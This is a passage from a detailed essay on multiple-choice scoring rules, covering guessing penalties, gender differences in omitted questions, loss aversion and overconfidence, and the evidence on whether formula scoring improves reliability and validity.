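Unlike the randomized experiments, the Chilean reform had no comparison group, because every applicant moved to the new rule in the same year. According to the Council of Rectors, the math test also gained pilot questions that year, and the practice tests followed new syllabi. A syllabus that suited women better could narrow the gap in math scores without any change in guessing, but it would be a less natural explanation for a narrower gap in omissions. Baldiga's experiment also shows that a penalty can create a gap in omissions when the questions stay the same. Removing the penalty is therefore the most plausible cause of at least part of the change.

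Men still earned most of the top scores after the reform removed the penalty. The Council of Rectors' *253 National Scores in the Admission Process 2015* (2014) reports that men obtained 200 of the 253 perfect scores, or 79%. This is a poor test of the reform, since people who earn perfect scores probably omit almost nothing with or without a penalty.

*Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language*, another study of Chilean exams, suggests that competition may contribute to the gender gap. It compares male and female twins from the same families, in six cohorts, on a national 10th-grade test that has no consequences for students and on the PSU, a national test they took two years later. In math, men's lead was larger on the PSU. In language, women led on the 10th-grade test and men led on the PSU. The twins' school grades showed no similar shift over those years, so age alone does not explain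 the change.

Comparing twins controls for family background, but the two exams could differ in content and scoring as well as in stakes. Any cohorts that took the PSU before the reform also faced the penalty. Competition and the penalty could both have contributed to the shift, but comparing the two tests can't separate their effects.

### Studies that found little or no harm

Researchers agree more about whether women omit more questions than about whether omissions hurt their scores. Iriberri and Rey-Biel report that recent studies consistently find that women omit more questions than men when blanks and wrong answers are scored differently, but they list two that found little or no harm to women's scores. Funk and Perrone tested each student in a large microeconomics class with and without a penalty and found that the penalty did not hurt women. They point to the higher average ability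 of the women in their sample as a reason. Akyol, Key and Krishna estimated that negative marking lowered the scores of women and risk-averse students, but by so little that they favored keeping it.

*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (2013) reports no significant gender difference on negatively marked tests with a single right answer. It also describes earlier studies with conflicting results. In eight years of exams for medical students, men did much better than women on true-false questions that allowed students to abstain, but women did better on short written answers. In another study, men outscored women on SAT questions when there was no penalty, but the difference was not significant when students also rated their confidence in each answer.

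Equal scores for men and women don't prove that a penalty is neutral, because women may know more but omit more questions, and the two effects can cancel out. Similarly, a male lead under a penalty could reflect better knowledge rather than a biased penalty. The most informative studies test the same people with and without a penalty, as Funk and Perrone did, or find out how people would have answered the questions they omitted, as Baldiga did. Even these studies can disagree, since the points people lose by omitting questions depend on how many they omit and how much they know about them.

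### The fairness argument

People who consider penalties unfair argue that a test score should depend only on what a person knows. If a penalty also lowers the scores of cautious people, a university that admits students by score may choose a man over a woman who knows at least as much.

Supporters of the argument can point to other evidence that multiple-choice scores understate women's ability. Baldiga cites studies in which women did worse relative to men on multiple-choice tests than on essay tests, and others in which women earned better first-year college grades than their SAT scores predicted. Omitted questions could partly explain these results, but so could differences in writing ability, study habits or choice of courses.

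Defenders of the penalty reply that the effect is small, and the experiments do suggest modest averages, from 0.05 standard deviations in Madrid to about 0.1 in the laboratory. Tannenbaum analyzed the math section of the fall 2001 SAT and made a much larger estimate, that omissions could explain up to 40% of the gender gap in scores. He used observational data, so his estimate depends more on how well he could separate caution from knowledge.

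A small average difference can matter when many people compete for few places. Atwater and Saygin report that one point was worth 1,689 ranks at the 95th percentile of the Turkish ranking. Most applicants will get the same place under either rule, but a few unnecessary blanks can decide the result for those close to a cutoff.

Penalties also have a benefit, because they discourage guesses that add luck to the scores. But luck doesn't favor either sex and tends to even out on a longer test, while a cautious person can keep losing marks because each additional question is another chance to leave an answer blank.

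A more serious difficulty for the argument is that some people still omit questions when there is no penalty. Ben-Shakhar and Sinai found that among high school students in Jerusalem, girls omitted more questions than boys even on a test that deducted nothing for errors and told students to guess when unsure. The girls in Madrid also left more blanks than boys in the part of the contest where a blank earned nothing. A similar habit may affect surveys of political knowledge, where nobody loses marks. Mondak and Anderson attributed 20% to 40% of the gender gap in these surveys to men's greater tendency to guess instead of choosing "I don't know".

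An omitted question loses a candidate more points under number-right scoring, which has no penalty for wrong answers. At the success rate in Baldiga's experiment, each blank loses 0.39 points on average without a penalty, compared with 0.24 with one. The 1.27 extra questions that women omitted under the penalty lost them about 0.3 points. Without the penalty, omitting just 0.8 more questions than men would have put them at the same disadvantage. Omissions almost vanished in the experiment when there was no penalty, but an exam board can't assume the same result unless candidates understand that they no longer lose points for wrong answers.

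Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that a gender-neutral rule must score blanks and errors the same. Such a rule removes the incentive that widened the gender gap in their contest, but their data show that it ensures equal treatment only if candidates also answer every question.

### Reducing the gap without a new rule

An exam board can also try to change how candidates approach the test. Rosich, Suárez and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, using seven versions of a test. Four versions used a treatment they call "sanitized", one used stress reappraisal, and two were controls. Stress reappraisal, a technique from psychology, encourages people to think that nervousness can help them perform.

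Both interventions reduced the gender gaps in omitted questions and in performance. Stress reappraisal had the larger effect, cutting the gap in omissions by more than half and almost eliminating the gap in performance. Performance here means the share of answered questions that people got right. Answering questions they would have left blank usually lowers that share, because these are the questions they are least sure about. The treatment must therefore have affected more than the number of questions women answered, such as how clearly people thought during the test or which questions they chose to answer.

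## How large a penalty should be

The neutral penalty makes a blind guess worth zero points on average, but an examiner can choose a larger one. Deducting a full point for each error on a four-option test would discourage many more guesses and so reduce the points gained by luck. It would also make scores depend more on how willing people are to answer when unsure. Researchers who have tried to find the best balance disagree, with some recommending a relatively high penalty and others none, partly because they measure the harm in different ways.

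In *How to score a multiple choice test?*, an article for the Paris School of Economics, Direr describes a choice between two kinds of error. When people guess, luck affects their scores. Leaving a question blank avoids this, but then the examiner can't tell who had some idea of the answer and who had none.

The two errors are easier to compare under the version of the rule that gives credit for blanks. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and a blank earns points equal to the answering threshold. Someone with a 35% chance of being right earns 0.35 points on average by answering, with a standard deviation of 0.48. If the threshold is 50%, which corresponds to a full-point penalty, a blank always earns half a point, whether the person had a 45% chance of being right or no idea.

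### Three people with the same knowledge

Suppose three people take a test of 50 four-option questions. Each knows ten answers for certain. The option they favor has a 60% chance of being right on ten of the remaining questions, 45% on another ten, 35% on another ten, and 25%, no better than a blind guess, on the last ten.

The first person is neutral, judges these chances correctly and wants the highest expected score. The second also judges them correctly but gives a lost mark twice the weight of a gained one. In general, someone who gives losses w times the weight of gains will want to answer only when

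p > wL/(1+wL)

With a weight of 2, the threshold is 40% when the penalty is a third of a point, as in the earlier example of loss aversion, and 67% when the penalty is a full point. The third person is neutral about losses but overconfident, overestimating each uncertain answer's chance of being right by 20 percentage points. The table gives their average scores.

| Penalty | Neutral | Weighs losses double | Overconfident |
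|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| 1/3 | 18.7 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

Without a penalty, all three answer everything and get the same average score.

With a penalty of a third of a point, the loss-averse person leaves twenty questions blank. Ten of these are blind guesses, which would have gained nothing on average, but the ten with a 35% chance of being right would have added 1.3 points. The overconfident person answers every question and loses nothing by it, because under the neutral penalty, answering is worse on average than leaving a blank only when the person holds a false belief.

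With a full-point penalty, the neutral person now answers only the twenty questions they have at least a 60% chance of getting right. The loss-averse person answers only the ten certain ones and gives up 2 points. The overconfident person also answers the questions with 45% and 35% chances, loses 4 points on them and finishes last.

An examiner who sees only the answers can't tell whether a candidate omits questions because they doubt what they know or because they hate losing marks. Someone who underestimated every chance of being right by 15 percentage points would omit the same questions as the loss-averse person under both penalties.

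The raw scores exaggerate some of these gaps, because a larger penalty widens the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. We can correct for this by rescaling the scores so that a right answer is always worth 1 point more than a wrong one. The loss-averse person is then 1 point behind the neutral person under both penalties, while the overconfident person's deficit grows from zero to 2 points.

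Luck affects scores less as the penalty rises. On the same scale, the standard deviation of the neutral person's score is 3.0 points without a penalty. It falls to 2.7 with a penalty of a third of a point, if the person omits the blind guesses, and to 1.5 with a full-point penalty. In this example, the full-point penalty halves the effect of luck but creates a difference of up to 2 points between the scores of people who know the same amount.

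### The cost of misjudging one's chances

The formula for omitted questions in the previous section also gives the cost of overconfidence. An answer whose real chance p is below the threshold t loses an average of

(1+L)(t - p)

points compared with a blank. Overconfident people give such answers when their real chance is just below the threshold. The more overconfident they are, the more of these answers they give, and the further below the threshold the worst ones fall. If the questions are spread evenly over the range of chances, doubling the overconfidence doubles the number of bad answers and also doubles the average loss on each, so the total loss is four times as large. Underconfidence has a similar cost, through omissions of questions whose real chance is just above the threshold.

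Small errors in judging how likely an answer is to be right lose few points on average, while large ones lose many, especially under a heavy penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests a deduction of 9 points as one of the possible values for AI models. With that deduction, an answer that seems 95% certain but has a 75% chance of being right loses 1.5 points on average.

### Why similar models give opposite advice

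In *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2007) simulated examinees to find the best penalty. They used item response theory, which models a person's chance of answering correctly based on the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and added a model of how students decide whether to answer. The best penalty in their simulations was "relatively high." It discriminated against risk-averse people, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevented.

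They tested the result under different assumptions. It held whether or not examinees could have partial knowledge, when risk aversion was related to knowledge, when the test had a pass mark, and under different ways of normalizing the score. They also recommend an average difficulty close to the average examinee's level of knowledge, with a wide spread of easier and harder questions.

In *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, Budescu and Bo (2015) also started from item response theory but reached the opposite conclusion, that any penalty harms both test-takers and examiners, even when test-takers fully understand the scoring rule. They combined item response theory with prospect theory, so their simulated test-takers could be loss averse as well as risk averse. They found that test-takers always lose more than they should, especially those averse to risk and losses. For examiners, a harsher penalty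 makes the estimated scores more biased and their distribution more variable and more skewed.

Sočan (2015), in *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items*, cites these two pairs of researchers as an example of similar models leading to opposite conclusions about the size of the penalty. The difference between risk aversion and loss aversion probably explains some of the disagreement. A person who dislikes risk only in their total mark will be nearly neutral about one question out of fifty, because it can't change the total by much. Loss aversion can affect every question in full if the person sees each deduction as a separate loss, so a model that includes it will tend to show more harm from the same penalty. The assumption has some support from real exams, since *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items* (2021) reports that 334 students were generally averse to risk and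 losses on questions they were likely to get right.

The two pairs of researchers also use different standards. Espinosa and Gardeazabal weigh the harm to risk-averse people against the error the penalty prevents, and accept some unfairness if the scores become more accurate overall. Budescu and Bo's results concern bias and the shape of the score distribution, which don't always matter to an examiner.

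Bias that lowers everyone's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The neutral person in the example above drops from 26.5 points to 12 without knowing any less, but an examiner who only needs a ranking can ignore the part of that drop that everyone shares. Greater variance can also be harmless. If everyone answered every question regardless of the penalty, deducting a third of a point per wrong answer would raise the variance of the raw scores by 78%, and deducting a full point would quadruple it, but the ranking would stay the same.

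Budescu and Bo's finding that the penalty affects people unequally is the stronger objection, because unequal effects change the ranking. Espinosa and Gardeazabal agree that this happens but disagree with them about how much it matters compared with luck. That depends on how much real candidates differ in temperament.

### When loss aversion helps the examiner

A third standard is the average squared difference between people's scores and their ability, which counts both bias and luck. In *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests*, Direr chooses the marks for wrong answers and for omissions together to minimize this difference. He assumes that examinees are loss averse and still finds it efficient to encourage the least able to omit, unless the test has a very large number of questions. In an earlier version of the paper, he explains that the answers of the least able are essentially noise,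 and that the incentive to omit should be stronger on a shorter test.

Length matters because, as the number of questions grows, the error from omitting them grows faster than the error from luck in answering them. As a rough example, suppose someone has a 35% chance of getting each of ten questions right, and a right answer earns one point, a blank half a point and a wrong answer nothing. Omitting all ten earns 5 points, which is 1.5 more than the person would average by answering them. The standard deviation from luck in answering is also about 1.5 points, so the two errors are about equal. With forty such questions, the error from omitting is 6 points, but the standard deviation from answering is only about 3.

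Direr's earlier version also reports that loss aversion makes scores more accurate, because it leads people to omit more. This seems to contradict Budescu and Bo, who find that loss-averse people suffer most, but the damage comes mainly from differences between candidates. If all candidates gave losses double weight, an examiner could deduct a sixth of a point on four-option questions and get the 25% answering threshold that the neutral penalty is meant to produce. This adjustment doesn't work for a mixed group. With a deduction of a sixth, neutral candidates would gain an eighth of a point on average from every blind guess, and with a deduction of a third, loss-averse candidates would omit questions they should answer.

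Sočan simulated such a mixed group, with a million examinees whose risk aversion varied independently of their knowledge. The tests had 15 or 50 questions with three options each, and formula scoring deducted half a point for each wrong answer. When examinees could omit questions, their formula scores always tracked their knowledge more closely than their number-right scores, and the advantage was larger on the longer test.

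However, each simulated examinee required the same level of confidence before answering under both scoring rules. Examinees therefore left questions blank under number-right scoring even though wrong answers weren't penalized, which gave an advantage to those more willing to guess. The simulation supports using a penalty when candidates will omit questions under either rule. It is weaker evidence against dropping the penalty and persuading everyone to answer. It also tested only the neutral penalty, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would be better.

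### Estimates from Turkish applicants

Akyol, Key and Krishna (*Hit or Miss?*, 2022) estimated how much real candidates differ in their willingness to answer, using scores from Turkey's university entrance exam, which has a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers. They did not have applicants' answers to each question, so they used the pattern of total scores to infer how often people skipped questions.

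The scores a person can get depend on how many questions they omit. On a section with 45 questions, someone who answers everything can score 45, 43.75, 42.5 and so on, in steps of 1.25 points. Someone who omits one question can score 44, 42.75, 41.5 and so on. Each further omission shifts the possible scores by a quarter-point, until the fifth brings them back to the first series. So you can't tell from a single score how many questions a person omitted. But if most applicants answer everything, many more scores will fall in the first series than in the others. Akyol and colleagues used this bunching to estimate a model in which each applicant's threshold for answering depends on gender and ability.

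In a summary for VoxEU, Akyol and colleagues report that high-ability men skipped a question if they were less than about 26% sure of the answer, and high-ability women if they were less than about 27% sure. An applicant indifferent to risk would have answered whenever they were more than 20% sure. Women were more cautious than men at every level of ability, and both became more cautious as their expected scores rose. The researchers suggest that top students worry about losing fractions of a point that could keep them out of a top university, while weaker students may need luck to get in at all. The pattern also fits *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, in which people guessed more when they expected a low grade.

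Akyol and colleagues used the model to simulate exams with no penalty, with a larger penalty and with more questions. The top scorers were more able on average with a larger penalty and less able with none. Raising the penalty from a quarter-point to a full point improved precision about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 to 70 questions. The proportion of men among the top scorers hardly changed in any of these simulations.

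Gender differences in caution had little effect for two reasons. A man and a woman with the same knowledge behave differently only on questions where their chance of being right is between 26% and 27%, and there are few such questions. The woman also loses little by skipping them, because answering would gain her only about 0.08 points per question on average.

If loss aversion alone produced these thresholds, the men would be weighting losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains and the women about 1.5 times, both well below the 2 in the three-person example. With the same weights, a full-point penalty would raise the thresholds to about 58% for men and 60% for women. That gap would still be small, which supports the finding that a larger penalty would barely change the gender balance.

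Participants in Baldiga's laboratory experiment were much more cautious. They faced the same 20% threshold but skipped questions they thought they had a better than even chance of getting right. The Turkish applicants had far more at stake and more reason to learn how the scoring worked, which may explain some of the difference. But Akyol and colleagues inferred the applicants' confidence from their scores, while Baldiga asked participants directly. If those inferences are wrong, the estimates of the applicants' caution will be wrong too.

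The simulated full-point penalty is also much harsher than the only penalty in the data. Overconfidence is hard to detect from scores under a neutral penalty, because overconfident and neutral people who answer everything get the same average score. In the three-person example, overconfidence had no effect at a third of a point and the largest effect of all at a full point. If many applicants are overconfident, a full-point penalty could rank them less accurately than the simulation suggests.

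The effect of removing the penalty is easier to predict, because applicants would then have no reason to leave anything blank. The Turkish study is therefore better evidence for keeping a quarter-point penalty than for raising it to a full point.

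## Whether formula scoring makes test scores more reliable and valid

The main technical argument for formula scoring is that it reduces the effect of luck on scores. If people leave a question blank instead of guessing, their scores should be more consistent across equivalent tests and predict later performance better. Critics reply that people skip questions because of temperament as well as ignorance, so the rule replaces one kind of error with another. Researchers have compared scoring with and without the penalty since the 1920s and have mostly found small differences, some in favor of each.

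### Lord's argument

Lord compared two answer sheets from the same person, one completed under formula scoring and the other under number-right scoring. He assumed that the person guesses at random on the second sheet wherever they left a blank on the first, and gives the same answer to every other question, including those on which they have partial knowledge.

Suppose that on a test of n questions with k options each, this person gets R right, gets W wrong and omits m. Their formula score is FS = R - W/(k-1). Under number-right scoring they guess on the m questions and get B of them right, so they score R + B. To put this on the same scale as the formula score, multiply it by k/(k-1) and subtract n/(k-1). Since n = R + W + m, the result simplifies to

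rescaled number-right score = FS + (kB - m)/(k-1)

The last term is pure luck. B averages m/k, so the term averages zero, and its variance is m/(k-1). If nobody omits a question, m and B are both zero, and the two rules rank everyone identically. Otherwise, the number-right score is the formula score plus random noise.

Andrà and Magnano derive the same linear relation between a person's average scores under the two rules, and conclude that formula scoring would be pointless if Lord's assumption were true. That would follow if everyone had average luck, but most candidates take an exam only once, so their luck doesn't average out.

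A blind guess on a four-option question has a variance of 1/4 × 3/4, or 0.1875, so twelve guesses have a variance of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. People who guess on twelve such questions gain 3 points on average, but because of luck, about one in six gains 5 or more and about one in six gains 1 or none.

Subtracting a fraction of the wrong answers doesn't remove this variation. Zimmerman and Williams point out in *Effect of Chance Success Due To Guessing on Error of Measurement* that the formula takes too much from some guessers and too little from others. The improvement Lord describes comes only when people skip questions instead of guessing, so it should be largest for the weakest candidates, who have the most questions to leave blank. In *Relative Efficiency of Number-Right and Formula Scores*, Lord (1974) derived a formula for comparing the two scores at each level of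 ability.

### Why a small loss can require many more questions

In *Formula Scoring and Validity*, Lord (1962) calculated how much validity a test loses, in a simplified case, when examiners give up formula scoring. The loss was generally small as a change in correlation, but not necessarily small when expressed as the number of questions an examiner could cut for the same loss of validity.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose everyone taking a test of 60 four-option questions omits 12 of them. Their number-right scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and a reliability of 0.90. The variance is therefore 64, of which 57.6 reflects stable differences between people and 6.4 is error. If everyone guesses blindly on the 12 questions instead, the error variance rises by 2.25, to 8.65, and reliability falls to 0.87.

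Validity changes with the square root of reliability, so a correlation of 0.50 with later grades would fall only to 0.49. But the error variance is 35% larger, so the examiner would need a test 35% longer, with 81 questions instead of 60, to restore the old reliability.

Lord (1964), in *The Effect of Random Guessing on Test Validity*, also used real data to estimate how much validity tests would have lost if examinees had answered at random the questions they preferred to omit. Because the estimate assumes random guessing, it can't show whether examinees would have done better than chance on those questions.

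### How caution affects the scores

In many of the experiments described earlier, people did better than chance when they answered questions they had first left blank. So when people leave questions blank, their scores miss some of what they know, and this affects cautious people more than bold people.

Suppose half the candidates on the same 60-question test omit 12 questions on which they would have a 40% chance of being right. The other half know just as much but answer them. Under the neutral penalty of a third of a point, each of these answers is worth 0.2 points on average, so the cautious half score an average of 2.4 points lower, which adds 1.44 to the variance of the formula scores. But their omissions also remove the luck involved in answering those questions, which would have added 2.56 to the variance, averaged over all candidates.

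In this example formula scoring still removes more error than it adds, but the advantage is much smaller than under Lord's assumption. If the test had about 107 questions and people omitted the same proportion, formula scoring would add as much error as it removed, because the effects of luck partly cancel out over a longer test, while the effects of caution don't.

Caution can also make reliability misleading. Someone who is cautious on one test will probably be cautious on the next and lose points both times. Any stable difference between people raises reliability, whether in knowledge or in temperament. Formula scores can therefore be more reliable than number-right scores but less valid as a measure of knowledge.

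Rowley and Traub raised the problem of validity in 1977. Frary credits them with what may be the first published argument that formula scoring does harm if even a few test-takers underrate what they know. Those test-takers are at an unfair disadvantage, and their scores partly measure something the examiner didn't intend to.

Formula scoring can also lower validity by using up time. Frary notes that some examinees agonize over whether they know enough to guess. If they don't reach the last questions, they score lower than less deliberate people with the same knowledge, and their scores don't reflect what they know about the material in those questions.

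### What the earlier comparisons found

Freeman's 1952 survey found that the effect of formula scoring on validity was indeterminate. Freeman could draw no broad generalization from the experiments and listed time pressure among the factors that needed more research. The 1973 review by Diamond and Evans covered a wide range of seemingly contradictory results and described flaws in the studies' methods.

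Some of the conflict probably arises because the researchers compared different things. Andrà and Magnano report that Patnaik and Traub found higher internal consistency with formula-weighted scores, but that Hambleton, Roberts and Traub found no significant increase. Internal consistency is the extent to which a test's questions rank people in the same way, and researchers often use it to estimate reliability from a single sitting.

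The formula-scoring methods that Hakstian and Kansup studied needed special training and considerably more time than number-right scoring. When the researchers compared tests that took equally long, formula scoring did not significantly increase reliability or validity, and it significantly reduced validity on a test of mathematical reasoning. This comparison is fairer because an examiner could use the extra time to ask more questions. However, all three research teams were studying ways to credit partial knowledge, so their results are weaker evidence about the simple neutral penalty.

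Angoff and Schrader (1981), in *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*, tested Lord's assumption more directly. They used two forms of the SAT's verbal section, a College Board chemistry test and parts of the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. They compared large, equivalent groups that received instructions for either formula scoring or number-right scoring, then applied the formula to everyone's answers.

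Both groups should have the same average formula score if people would only have guessed randomly on the questions they omitted. If they would have done better than chance, the group with number-right instructions should score higher. Angoff and Schrader found the scores directly comparable. Their subsequent journal article, *A Study of Hypothesis Basic to the Use of Rights and Formula* (1984), concluded that people would have done no better than chance on the questions they omitted.

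Albanese reanalyzed the study and estimated above-chance success in one phase, which makes this conclusion less secure. Equal averages also don't show that the assumption holds for each person. Some people may lose marks by omitting questions they could answer, while others save marks by omitting questions on which they are misinformed. These effects can cancel out in the average and still change individual ranks. Angoff and Schrader wanted to know whether a testing program could change its instructions without disrupting its score scale. The averages were more useful for that purpose than they are for judging validity.

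Simulations have also found little difference. In 1982, Frary simulated moderately difficult tests without time pressure and found no discernible advantage for formula scoring in reliability or validity. Direr likewise found that the two rules measure ability with similar error. In his simulations, encouraging everyone to answer was efficient only on tests of more than about 80 questions. An examiner using either rule would need about 30% more questions, on average, to match the accuracy of his most efficient rule. Changing the marks for blanks and errors together could therefore improve accuracy more than choosing between the two usual rules.

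### Dutch medical students

The progress tests at Dutch medical schools are a good setting for comparing the scoring rules. Several times a year, students in every year take the same test, with questions at the level of a graduating doctor. First-year students can't be expected to know most of the answers, so they would have to guess often under number-right scoring. The schools long used formula scoring with a "don't know" option, which counts as an omission.

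An earlier article, *The effect of a ‘don't know’ option on test scores* (1999), compared the two rules on ordinary true-false course exams for second- and third-year students. Formula scoring gave higher reliability, but students who rarely guessed got lower scores under it. Two groups of researchers later cited this article in their advice about progress tests, one to recommend against formula scoring and the other to recommend it for its reliability.

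*The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized experiment conducted during a regular progress test for radiology trainees in the Netherlands. The 337 participants each answered 100 true-false questions under formula scoring and then another 100 under number-right scoring. Two groups took the two sets in opposite orders, so each set appeared under both rules.

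*Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) used a similar design with 298 students in years two to four at four Dutch medical schools. The questions came from old progress tests and had two to five options. The two experiments reached opposite results.

| Experiment | Reliability with formula scoring | Reliability with number-right scoring |
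|---|---|---|
| Ravesloot and colleagues, average of ten groups | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, first test | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, second test | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The radiology experiment grouped test-takers by year of training and set of questions, and formula scoring was more reliable than number-right scoring in nine of the ten groups. In those nine, the number-right test would have needed between 33 and 230 more questions to be as reliable, which supports Lord's point about test length. But everyone took the number-right half of the test after the formula-scored half and wasn't used to number-right scoring, so fatigue or unfamiliarity could have made those scores less reliable.

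Ravesloot and colleagues also found that caution affected formula scores. After they adjusted for year of training, gender and which questions people answered, number-right scores explained 27% of the variation in formula scores. How often people chose "don't know", including how its effect differed between men and women, explained another 8%. Among people with similar number-right scores and training, those who chose "don't know" more often got lower formula scores, and the effect was larger for people who knew more.

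That 8% may overstate the effect of temperament, because some of it could reflect differences in knowledge that the number-right test missed. That test had a reliability of only 0.62, so two people with the same score could differ quite a lot in knowledge. The one who knew less would tend to choose "don't know" more often and also get a lower formula score.

The second experiment has different weaknesses. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues used a Rasch model, a form of item response theory in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Before calculating reliability, they removed dysfunctional questions, such as those where students who chose a wrong answer were more able on average than those who chose the right one. They removed 36 under formula scoring and 12 under number-right scoring.

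Removing more questions from the formula-scored tests lowered their reliability by making them shorter. If each test lost only its own dysfunctional questions, the formula-scored tests kept 84 and 80 questions and the number-right tests kept 94 each. Adjusting for length would raise the formula-scoring figures to about 0.75 and 0.80, closer to the number-right figures of 0.80 and 0.82 but still below them. The researchers also had to use a different version of the Rasch model for each scoring rule, so the rule may not be the only reason for the remaining gap.

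The two experiments probably disagree partly because of their choice of questions and students. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues excluded first-year students and very hard questions, which reduced the blind guessing that formula scoring could prevent. The radiologists, by contrast, chose "don't know" on about 28% of questions.

Guessing also does more damage on true-false questions. By the formula above, each blind guess adds 1/(k-1) to the variance, which is 1 on a true-false question and a third on a four-option question. On this calculation, the "don't know" option should help reliability more on true-false tests, although Ravesloot and colleagues expect it to affect reliability about equally in both formats.

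Neither experiment checked the scores against a later test of knowledge. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) could, because Dutch medical schools changed their progress test in 2022. The old test had 200 questions and used formula scoring. The new one has no "don't know" option and is adaptive, so a computer chooses harder or easier questions based on the student's earlier answers. The study compared the results of 5,914 students who took both.

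Students' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.74. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new one. For first-year students, one standard deviation more blanks went with a score 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test. The effect was smaller in each later year and fell to 0.22 in the fifth. If formula scores had fully captured what students knew, the number of blanks should have added little to the prediction. This suggests that formula scoring underrated cautious students, especially early in their studies.

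However, the comparison was not randomized. Most students took the new test months after the old one, and those who had left many blanks may also have been more diligent and learned more in between. On the new test, students also had to answer each question before seeing the next, which could have suited some better than others.

van Wijk and colleagues also sorted students into clusters with similar scores and numbers of blanks. Within most fifth-year clusters, students who had left more blanks did worse on the new test. They suggest that some experienced students had learned to use the "don't know" option to hide gaps in their knowledge. But they formed the clusters partly from scores on the new test, and sorting people by an outcome can distort its relation to other measures. The overall result for each year is therefore easier to interpret.

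### When Frary would still use the rule

Frary concluded in 1988 that formula scoring generally did little good or harm, and he gave two likely reasons. If few test takers are completely ignorant about a question, they will guess about as much as a group under either rule. And if test takers ignore the advice not to guess blindly, their formula scores will contain as much luck as their number-right scores. In both cases the two rules rank test takers nearly the same way.

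He therefore thought formula scoring was unsuitable for most classroom tests. Few students will be totally ignorant about many questions if the teaching has been reasonably effective and the test covers what they should know. He also advised against formula scoring for most professional licensing exams. He would consider it only where many people can't eliminate even one option on many questions, and he named two such cases.

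A highly speeded test is one on which most people would do very well if they had unlimited time. Suppose someone reaches 60 of 100 four-option questions. Under number-right scoring, they should fill in the other 40 at random just before time runs out. They would gain 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and those points would not reflect how fast they work. With a neutral penalty, they lose nothing on average by leaving the 40 questions blank.

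Frary's other case is a hard test with a low pass mark, such as some tests for employment or teacher certification. Luck can decide who passes such a test. Foley (2016) calculates in *Getting Lucky* that on a test of 100 four-option questions, the pass mark must be at least 33 to keep a blind guesser's chance of passing below 5%. If candidates can retake the test three times, it must be at least 36.

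Formula scoring does little to prevent lucky passes. A candidate who knows nothing has good reason to guess, because leaving everything blank means certain failure. If the examiner converts a pass mark of 33 right answers to the equivalent formula score of 10⅔, the guesser is just as likely to pass as before. The rule can reduce luck among people who follow the instructions, but the candidates least likely to pass have the least reason to follow them. Foley suggests other remedies, such as questions with more options, or extra easy questions so that the examiner can raise the pass mark without demanding more ability.

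Even in his two cases, Frary would use formula scoring only if it meaningfully improved reliability and validity. He also wanted examiners to find out how many people it harmed before they used it repeatedly.

### What the score is for

Better data could settle some of this dispute. Researchers can measure how well people would do on the questions they omit, how much caution varies among people who know the same amount, and how long people take to decide whether to guess. They could also randomly assign candidates to one of the two rules and compare their scores with an independent measure of knowledge. This would be more informative than comparing internal consistency again, because consistent caution can also raise internal consistency.

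What a score should measure is not an empirical question. If a university wants to predict grades, it may not matter whether a penalty partly measures caution, as long as the scores predict better. Thurstone's method of setting the deduction by its predictive value follows this reasoning. Freeman similarly concluded in a survey that the best formula for a given test requires separate weights for right answers, wrong answers and sometimes omissions, but warned that finding them could be impractically laborious. If the university instead wants to know how much candidates have learned, the effect of caution is an error even when it improves the prediction.

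Medical educators often also want formula scoring to encourage students to recognize what they don't know. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study of a Portuguese medical school, describes it as a way to do this and to reduce random noise. A doctor who guesses can harm a patient, so on this view a test should also measure how well students judge their own knowledge. Ravesloot and colleagues point out that some of the variation they attribute to "don't know" answers would then be relevant to the test's purpose.

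However, the neutral penalty does not reward students for recognizing that they know nothing about a question. Students who leave such a question blank get the same score on average as those who guess blindly. A larger penalty would reward leaving it blank, but timid students could also lose more marks compared with equally knowledgeable students who judge the risks well.

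## Scoring formats that credit partial knowledge

Under all the scoring rules described so far, an examinee either picks one option or leaves the question blank. This hides most of what examinees know about the questions they are unsure of. Since the 1950s, researchers have proposed formats in which examinees cross out wrong options, give each option a probability, or say how certain they are. These formats collect more information and reduce the need to guess, but they are harder to explain, and scores still depend partly on how examinees feel about risk.

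### What a single answer leaves out

Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, gives the example of a question with two options. One student thinks the first option has an 85% chance of being right, and another thinks it has a 51% chance. Both mark it and get the same score, although the first student is much surer. A third student gives it a 49% chance and marks the other option. The second and third students know almost exactly the same amount, but one gets full credit and the other gets none.

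When a question has more options, a single answer hides more of what the test-taker knows. *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* (Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys, 1978) uses a question that asks which word is closest in meaning to "whelp": puppy, snail, scratch, grindstone or duck. Suppose someone rules out three options and gives puppy a 60% chance and duck 40%. If they mark puppy, the examiner can't tell that they nearly chose duck. If they leave the question blank, they look the same as someone who has no idea.

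A penalty for wrong answers changes which response examinees choose, but it doesn't let them express more of what they know. On a five-option question, they can still respond in only six ways, counting a blank. Massengill and Shuford argued that examiners should let people report their confidence in every option, because a nearly continuous response can carry far more information.

### Crossing out wrong options

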